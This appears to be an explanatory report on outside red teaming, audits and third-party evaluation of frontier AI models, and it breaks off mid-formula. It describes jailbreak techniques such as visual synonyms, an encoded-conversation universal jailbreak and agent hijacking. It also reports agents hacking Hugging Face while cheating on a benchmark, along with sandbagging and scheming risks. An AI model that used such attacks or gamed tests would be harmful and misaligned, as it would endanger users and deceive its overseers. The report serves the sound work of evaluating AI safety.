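# Outside red teaming and third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: why developers use it, what it costs, and how independent it is

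## Who tests frontier models, and in what ways

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 they include OpenAI's Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude models. The developers that train and release them employ people to find out what each new model can do and how it might go wrong. These employees test whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, whether it will break into a computer system that nobody asked it to touch, and whether its safeguards against misuse hold up under attack. Developers also put some of these questions to outside scientists on short contracts, commercial firms, nonprofits and government institutes. Much of what the public learns about the results comes from the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a new model.

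Organisations can mean different things by "red teaming" and other testing terms. The distinctions between kinds of test still matter, because people can easily use the result of one kind to answer a question that requires another.

### The kinds of test

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Capability evaluations, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from the biology nonprofit SecureBio, test what a model can do at all. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. To test knowledge, AISI writes open-ended questions, has a language model grade the answers against a rubric from domain experts, and calibrates that grader against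 human scores. To test hacking skill, it hides a "flag" in a target computer and lets the model try to find it using software tools. Uplift studies, the slowest kind of test, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

A low score on a capability evaluation may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. To draw out more, AISI tries better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, added tools and ways around the safeguards, but it does not claim to get near the most that a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Scores can also be too high if testers tune the model on the same tasks that they then score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. With that precaution, a capability score is mostly a lower bound on what the model can do.

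Some outside tests measure what a model tends to do. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Its *Scheming research* lists, among other tests, a July 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, in-context scheming and sabotage.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that calls it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red teaming of GPT-4o's speech features found cases in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, a flaw that probably no one would have thought to write a benchmark for in advance. A red team can show that a flaw exists, but failing to find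 one is only weak evidence that there are none. AISI also uses the term for experts who probe what a model can do, either by following the set steps of a scenario or by starting from an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it only for attacks on safeguards.

Safeguard testing assesses how hard it is to get past a model's protections. Red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists other routes, such as long conversations that gradually weaken a model's refusals and requests that fall where two safety policies conflict. Safeguard testers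 need the model with its safeguards on, whereas capability evaluators would rather have them off because a refusal hides what the model can do.

Outsiders can also leave the model alone and examine the developer's own tests. The Forum describes three ways of doing so:

- In replication, assessors re-run the developer's evaluations, often just the surprising results or those close to a danger threshold.
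- In a methodology review, they ask whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A hacking exercise might test real offensive skill, or it might test puzzle-solving.
- In a holistic review, they follow the developer's reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

Some outside reviewers assess whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, did this in 2025 when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, using unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers who only read about a test will miss bugs that appear when someone runs it.

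An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR documented the episode with Redwood Research, another nonprofit, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Investigators can then say what happened, and possibly why it happened and whether it was a one-off.

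An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor might take a company's published promise to monitor its internal AI agents, then check records and interview staff to see whether the company keeps it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should look at the whole organisation, because weak information security or bad decision-making can cause harm even when a model never reaches the public. At the lower of their four assurance levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They say the best current practice reaches only level one, and levels three and four are not yet feasible.

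### Who the outside evaluators are

Individual experts have tested frontier models for longer than any other outside group. Some are skilled at attacking models, while others have expertise in a particular field. For example, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. Academic groups do similar work.

Commercial testers range from specialists to general consultancies. Accenture evaluates Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty. Goodfire analyses OpenAI's models during training runs, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

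A few nonprofits and research organisations do much of the specialised testing. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, SecureBio covers biology and Apollo Research covers scheming. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour more broadly. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for).

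Britain's AISI is the best-funded regular tester among governments. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 a minister confirmed that it was testing Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This access is not guaranteed. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that a month earlier the US administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure.

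The American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now has "Super Intelligence" in its name and is abbreviated CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

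Finally, members of the public can take part through bug bounties and open challenges, in which an organiser offers prizes for attacks that work.

| Kind of evaluator | Who pays | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | The developer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free model use, and some decline | The developer's staff; the public sees a summary in the system card |
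| Commercial firms | Usually the developer. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, as Tom's Guide reports | The developer first. OpenAI's researchers are Goodfire's main audience, though ITPro notes that it will also publish |
| Nonprofits | Largely funders other than the developers. METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond model access and free computing | The developer, and the public after redactions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
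| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Officials and the developer. AISI has published some results; the US centre has stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press |
| The public, through bounties | The organiser of the bounty, often the developer | The organiser, who decides what to release |

### When testing happens

Training produces saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and outsiders can test any of them if the developer allows it. An early checkpoint without safeguards partly reveals the model's raw abilities, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that such versions are awkward to use and that testing them may underestimate what the finished model can do. Findings can also become outdated as training continues. However, early testing does help show where a behaviour comes from. METR's work at OpenAI in late 2026 focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning,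 the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

Developers use new models internally, often long before release. A model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company at this stage, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks in this period. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company, and the timing did not depend on a product launch.

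Testing traditionally happens in the weeks before release, when testers get something close to the final model and the developer can still add safeguards or postpone the launch. Time is short, though. SecureBio, for example, had four business days with Astra. In its early account, AISI described three tiers of testing to fit the limited time. Automated tests, including checking and reporting, take one to two weeks. Worrying or surprising results trigger another one to two weeks of manual work. A serious jump in capability calls for full expert red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

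After release, testers can examine the product that people actually use, with account monitoring and policy enforcement in place, but any flaw they find has already been exposed to every user. AISI gives several reasons to retest a model at this stage. The developer may have connected it to new tools, updated it significantly, or let customers fine-tune it. Even if the model has not changed, outside researchers may have found a better way to draw out its abilities.

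### OpenAI's three forms of outside work

In November 2025 OpenAI sorted its work with outside assessors into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts. It listed structured red teaming and its work with the British and American institutes separately.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusions about a model. Before GPT-5 launched, several organisations evaluated it this way in areas including long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and selected results from its own tests. Teams working on hacking and biology got versions with and without safeguards. Some organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

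OpenAI chose methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI worried that a malicious actor could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. It ran that attack itself, at a scale few outside groups could match, and then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with assessors. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

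In expert probing, specialists use the model on tasks from their own field and report through surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel devised end-to-end biological scenarios and worked through them with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. The panelists then scored how much the model would help a novice and how much it would help an expert like themselves. The novice score is an expert's estimate, whereas an uplift study measures what novices gain.

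The Frontier Model Forum instead classifies outside testing by purpose: confirming the developer's work, testing the same claims by different methods, or supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The two schemes overlap heavily, but an expert panel can fall under either of the last two purposes, depending on who designed the exercise.

### A short history, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI began using outside red teamers for its launches in 2022, with DALL-E 2. It ran these as separate campaigns, each with a group of experts chosen for one model. For GPT-4, in 2023, it brought in ARC Evals (later METR), an organisation with its own tests. ARC said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's risky capabilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and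 others as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures".

Britain set up its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it soon began joint testing with its American counterpart. Outside testers still did not always get access before release. METR and Apollo Research did their 2024 work on GPT-4o after the text version was public, according to passages quoted in *GPT-4o system card*. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It named METR, Apollo Research, a firm called Pattern Labs and the two government institutes.

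During 2026, outside testing started to become less tied to individual launches. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically. In September, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, six companies signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a period (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year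 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

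## Deciding what to test in-house and what to send outside

A developer's own staff can run most tests on a new model. Sending a test outside takes time and lets outsiders see information the company would rather keep secret. Developers do it anyway and give several reasons, some better documented than others.

### Why developers go outside

Developers often lack the right experts. OpenAI told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that any one organisation would struggle to hire world-class experts in every subject that matters to AI safety. Its example was a study of whether GPT-4 makes dangerous biological information easier to find, in which outside biosecurity specialists helped design the tasks, run the participants' safety training and grade the answers. Language skills and local knowledge are scarce too. OpenAI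 sought multilingual people for its Red Teaming Network because testers cannot judge political content or cultural bias without knowing the region.

Some tests require knowledge that is secret by law, so a developer cannot bring them in-house by hiring more people. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. For tests in this area, Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Agency staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users'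 data, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

Developers also need more testers before a release. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes outsiders as a way to add capacity "during periods of intensive testing" without keeping a large permanent team for every risk. Companies have documented this motive less well than the others. For example, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards across three campaigns but did not separate its staff's hours from outsiders' hours.

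Another reason to use outside testers is that people tend to miss the flaws in their own work, a risk OpenAI calls "self-confirmation". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the vulnerabilities with a hijacking attack on the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The team needed skills in both traditional hacking and machine learning to find it.

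Developers also want people to believe their results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, mentions experts "across and beyond OpenAI" under the heading "Build trust". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2026 that an outside opinion on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outside testing can also serve a commercial purpose. OpenAI listed "increasing adoption of AI" among the results of its work with government testers. More rigorous in-house testing cannot answer the complaint that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, made that complaint, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third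 Party Evaluations* (2024).

Developers send some work outside because they have promised to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, requires it to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

Finally, developers respond to pressure. OpenAI named its four embedded evaluators in the same week that California sued it. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI linked the new assessments to its commitments under the White House accord, but ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The accord is indeed voluntary, but a company that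 has just had a public scandal has obvious reasons to want outsiders to vouch for it.

### Motives that companies do not advertise

Critics suspect that developers also use outside testing to protect their reputation and keep regulators away. Concern for reputation is hard to separate from the credibility that companies openly seek, because a company that wants people to trust good safeguards and one that only wants to look careful could sign the same contract with the same evaluator. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but left out Altman's stronger promise in September of employee-level access, and suspected that the company was backing away from that promise.

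There is some evidence that outside testing serves companies' political aims. In a job advertisement for someone to manage its work with government institutes and other safety organisations, Anthropic asks for collaborations that "support Anthropic policy objectives", including common standards. That shows an interest in shaping the rules rather than preventing them.

OpenAI's public position is also hard to explain as a simple wish to avoid regulation. In June 2026 it proposed that the US government should have to evaluate the most capable models before release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). It also argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may deploy a model. A company that mainly wanted to keep control of its release dates might take this position.

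### What in-house teams do better

In-house testers can find out how the company trained the model, which safeguards it has and which attacks worked last time. OpenAI told NIST that testers need this kind of understanding to draw out everything a model can do. At a workshop that Stanford HAI described, Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's internal AI red team, said that knowing a product well helps her team see what harm it might do. Her team still brings in outside experts on particular harms.

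Employees also have continuous access, so they can test a checkpoint on the day it appears and repeat the test after every change. An outsider usually has to agree on access first and then reports on one version. This difference matters more when time is short, and shorter reviews probably hurt outsiders most because they have to learn about each model before they can test it well. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

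Developers can also protect secrets more easily when they test in-house. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to fully repeat a test if doing so would expose trade secrets or infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. Some experiments, such as the retraining attack on gpt-oss, are also too large for most outside groups.

Only the developer can fix what testers find. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. From May to August 2025, Britain's AISI repeatedly attacked OpenAI's prototype safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The teams met about once a week.

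A developer can give outsiders some of these advantages. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI could then find failures that a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding. Anthropic, meanwhile, plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. If that works, Anthropic will have less need for outsiders' skill at this kind of attack, but will still need their credibility just as much.

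The Frontier Model Forum concludes that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work. It thinks a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. It suggests that outsiders might also apply their own methods when a model is closer to one. It even allows internal staff to do this open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum's members are developers and probably prefer arrangements they control, but their point about who can repair a model is still correct.

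### Conflicts of interest on both sides

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, considers who should create the tests. An AI company has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass and to interpret the results generously. It could even train a model to hide a particular ability or reach a chosen score. Third-party evaluators that depend on repeat business from AI companies have a related problem, because a harsh report might lose them a customer. Sending a test outside may therefore reduce the conflict of interest, but it does not remove it.

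When companies and third parties both have poor incentives, Thurnherr and colleagues want publicly accountable government bodies to do more. Governments also have drawbacks, including high costs, slow bureaucracy and caution about spending on unproven methods. In their memo, they propose first asking who is capable of developing the test, then which of those candidates is most suitable. Their nine criteria include expertise, access to sensitive information, urgency, incentives, model access and cost. Most of these apply equally well to choosing who runs a test, and they acknowledge that developing and running a test are often hard to separate.

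### Three tests, worked through

Four of these considerations are enough to decide most cases: expertise, secrecy, speed and the need for credibility. The scores below are judgements, and a developer with different staff might reasonably change some of them.

| Test | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Need for credibility | Where it should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological-weapons knowledge test | High | High | Medium | High | Outside specialists write and grade it; they and the in-house team both run it |
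| Routine refusal test | Low | Low | High | Low | In-house |
| Review of the evidence behind a release decision | High | High | Medium | Very high | Outside reviewers, working from a case that in-house staff write |

The biological test needs virologists and other specialists, and few AI companies employ many of them. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating how much of this testing must go to a government institute for secrecy. Much of it can cover skills that are not sensitive in themselves, such as solving problems with laboratory methods, and needs no security clearance. A specialist nonprofit can write those questions, and a government institute can write the classified ones. Both can do this months before the model exists, so speed matters only when someone runs the test.

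The developer's engineers should help draw out the model's full ability, since an outside specialist, such as a biologist, may not know how. In-house staff can run part of the test on each checkpoint. The outside specialists should keep some questions to themselves and use them on the near-final model, so the developer cannot tune the model to the whole test.

A routine refusal test checks whether a model declines a fixed list of plainly forbidden requests and still answers harmless ones that look similar. Software can run it quickly, and the developer needs to repeat it whenever it changes the model or its safeguards, so sending the test outside would mostly add delay. However, the developer may need outside help with languages its staff do not speak, and if it publishes the refusal rate as evidence of safety, an outsider should re-run a sample. Finding clever ways around the refusals is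 much harder and a better use of an outsider's time.

The release review is the hardest of these to assign, because sending it outside makes it more credible but makes secrets harder to keep. In-house staff have to write the argument that the model is safe enough, because they know the evidence, but they should not also review it. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors that reviewers commonly find, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, ignoring results that do not fit, and assuming that attackers will not think of simple tricks.

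Credibility should matter more than secrecy here, because a company cannot judge itself independently, and a contract and a secure room can protect its secrets from outside reviewers. The reviewers should not depend on AI developers for their income, and they should start before the model is finished so that they have time to read carefully before launch. They should also test a few important claims directly.

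OpenAI's list of work for outsiders is similar. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas the company named in September 2026: safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for training and deployment, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and investigations of serious misalignment incidents. The release review and the biological test fit these areas, but the routine refusal test does not. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish.

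### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it will "work toward" regular public reviews of these reports by outsiders. It calls the practice an experiment. A full review is compulsory only when two conditions hold together:

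- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because AI has automated research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that it leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions.

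This is a narrow trigger, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is capable enough to meet it, which is not easy to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint Anthropic directors, has also been able to request a review whenever it wants. The Trust must approve the reviewers.

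The timing limits what a review can do, because outside reviewers may well be reviewing a decision that Anthropic has already made. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and any deployment that depends on it, then send the report to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback earlier, and that it will try to move the full review ahead of the board's. The yearly third-party check covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its judgements were right. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports when Anthropic introduced them, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

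OpenAI's promises are looser. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to deploy it. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI counts third-party evaluations as additional evidence on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, with advice from outside experts "as available and appropriate", which gives it wide discretion over when to consult them. This may change soon, as OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

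### Does outside testing change decisions?

Some critics think outside testing mostly reassures people, and that developers invite experts, thank them in the system card and release the model as planned. *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Aviv Ovadya, who red-teamed GPT-4, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". It adds that companies can mostly rely on their own judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If so, a company can decide that a serious danger reported by a tester is tolerable.

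Developers can reply that outside findings have changed their products, sometimes substantially. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different harmful requests. Government testers built it by encoding the conversation so that Anthropic's defences did not recognise it. Anthropic redesigned the architecture of its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from AISI in 2025 and made fixes to its product, policy enforcement and classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to succeed and triggered many warnings along the way, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an incentive to pick flattering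 examples, but the changes they describe are specific.

None of these accounts describes a launch that a company cancelled or delayed because of what an outsider found. OpenAI has written that outside assessments shape its deployment decisions, but in its most detailed example, gpt-oss, the assessors changed a test procedure. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release, so users were already exposed to the flaws. METR and Apollo Research also tested GPT-4o after its text launch.

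In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and tightened its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's more urgent work on safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The attack was a real incident with a victim, and OpenAI did not need a report from an outside evaluator to notice that something was wrong.

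Outside testing may influence a developer's decisions even if no launch has been cancelled because of it. A company might postpone a release and never say why. If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it in time, releasing the model on schedule is the right decision. The objection that testing is only for show is much stronger when the problem can't be patched, for example when the model is too capable for existing safeguards. Outside evaluators can then warn the developer and, if their contract allows, the public, but they cannot stop the release.

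Developers could answer the critics more convincingly by stating before a test which results would delay a launch. After every outside review, they could also publish the recommendations they rejected and their reasons, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

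## Choosing outside testers for different perspectives

Developers say they want outside testers with different perspectives, because extra testers add little if they all try the same things. A tester's perspective can mean their discipline, language and region, lived experience, attacker's mindset or incentives, and each of these tends to reveal different flaws.

### How testers can differ

Testers trained in a field are useful when a bad answer looks much like a good one. In a white paper on OpenAI's approach to external red teaming, Ahmad and colleagues list questions for testers in each field. In medicine, they ask whether a new model has become overconfident and whether it invents more citations. A doctor is more likely than a layperson to notice either problem.

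Testers who know a language and region can spot problems that others overlook. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singaporean agency that regulates and promotes the digital economy, gives an example. One tester asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester flagged this as a racial stereotype, which someone who didn't recognize the names' ethnic associations would have missed.

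Lived experience usually means belonging to a group that a model might insult or treat unfairly. Members may notice veiled insults or backhanded compliments that other people miss.

An attacker's mindset is the habit of asking how to make a system fail and how to combine small weaknesses into a serious one. It is most useful for finding security holes and ways past safeguards. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described their job mainly as security work in which they act as malicious hackers would. People with that background may lack expertise in other fields. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of linguistics, culture, law or ethics.

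Two equally skilled testers will look in different places if their incentives differ. An employee may not want to find a problem that delays the launch. A bounty hunter may stop at the easiest flaw that pays. In Singapore, testers earned three points for producing a flaw with a single prompt but one point for a flaw that took three prompts, because the organisers wanted short examples for a later benchmark. Of the accepted findings, 86% took a single exchange. The scoring probably explains part of that figure, and a developer worried about flaws that emerge slowly in long conversations would have to reward testers for finding those instead.

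### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI begins with a threat model, a ranked account of what could go wrong. Its own staff draft this before outsiders arrive, because they have seen the early test results and know where to expect new abilities. They also consider past policy problems and the product's likely uses. For each area, they ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Outsiders can add to the list later, but staff use it to decide whom to invite, so if no insider has thought of a risk, OpenAI may not invite anyone who would recognise it.

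The developer then chooses testers based on the threat model. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. Ahmad and colleagues also mention that testers might differ in education, gender, age, location and languages.

In 2023, OpenAI created the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts, so that it would not have to find new people before every launch. It invited applications from experts in fields ranging from chemistry to anthropology and child safety. Applicants did not need experience with AI, and the selection criteria included having no conflicts of interest. Members might work as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. The group for any one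 product can still be quite uniform. According to VentureBeat, the network's testers for ChatGPT Agent were 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Such a group is a reasonable choice for testing biological weapons risks, but would not be much use for finding the stereotype in the Singaporean prison story.

Next, OpenAI chooses a version of the model that suits the question. Testers may get several versions during one campaign.

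Testers also need a way to use the model and instructions that describe it, its safeguards and the priorities for testing. OpenAI keeps the instructions open-ended when it is looking for unknown risks, and sets the scenarios in advance when it already knows which risks it wants to test. The choice of interface affects who can take part. Programmers can use an API, a connection that lets their software send many prompts automatically. A historian or a nurse might be better off with the ordinary product, which also shows more accurately what users will experience. OpenAI also has a platform where testers see several of the model's answers side by side and answer set questions about them.

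Testers report their findings in a standard format. They typically record the prompt and the response, the type of problem, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and how they arrived at it. OpenAI's staff need that explanation because they may lack the background to see why a response is dangerous.

OpenAI turns some of its red teamers' findings into repeatable tests. Staff first check whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They can then use the testers' prompts as a basis for more test prompts. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 generated many more prompts from the ones red teamers had written, and an automated grader checked whether the system refused or rewrote those that broke the rules. A varied group of testers can improve these tests even if they find few flaws. Red teamers for GPT-4o, which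 can hold spoken conversations, had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to check the model's performance and refusals across speakers.

Ahmad and colleagues admit six limits:

- Findings go out of date as the model changes.
- Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- Working with harmful material can distress testers.
- A newly discovered way past the safeguards could help criminals if it leaks.
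- Testers with research or business interests get an early look at a model, which may give them an unfair advantage.
- As models improve, people need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a shorter summary published the same day as the white paper, leaves out the cost, the distress and the unfair advantage. The growing need for expertise is probably the most serious limit in choosing testers, because fewer people are qualified to test each better model. The white paper supports using varied testers with examples, but it does not compare groups of testers.

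### Why overlap matters

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model and a second team, working separately, finds 30. Twelve flaws are on both lists, so together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58. All figures in this example are illustrative.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws the model has in total. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was just as good at finding the flaws that the first team missed, it found 30% of all the flaws. Its own 30 findings are then 30% of the total:

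40 × 30 / 12 = 100

By this estimate, 42 flaws are still undiscovered. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of the next catch has marks.

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that the second team's chance of finding a flaw is the same whether or not the first team found it. Teams with the same training and habits break this assumption, because a flaw that is obvious to one will be obvious to the other. Suppose the model really has 100 flaws and the teams still find 40 and 30:

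| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | How this could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 46 | 50 | The teams think alike |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | The teams are independent |
| 3 | 67 | 400 | The teams mostly searched in different places |

If the teams think alike, they find 12 fewer flaws between them, and the estimate is also too low, so the developer would believe that only four flaws are left when there are 54. The estimate can also be too high. A biologist and a linguist may have almost no findings in common because they were looking for different things, so the method makes sense only when both teams search the same area.

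A little algebra shows how large the error is. Let N be the true number of flaws, a and b the average chance that each team finds a given flaw, and c the covariance between those chances. The covariance is positive when the flaws that are easy for one team also tend to be easy for the other. If the teams work separately, the expected overlap is N × (ab + c), so the estimate comes out at roughly:

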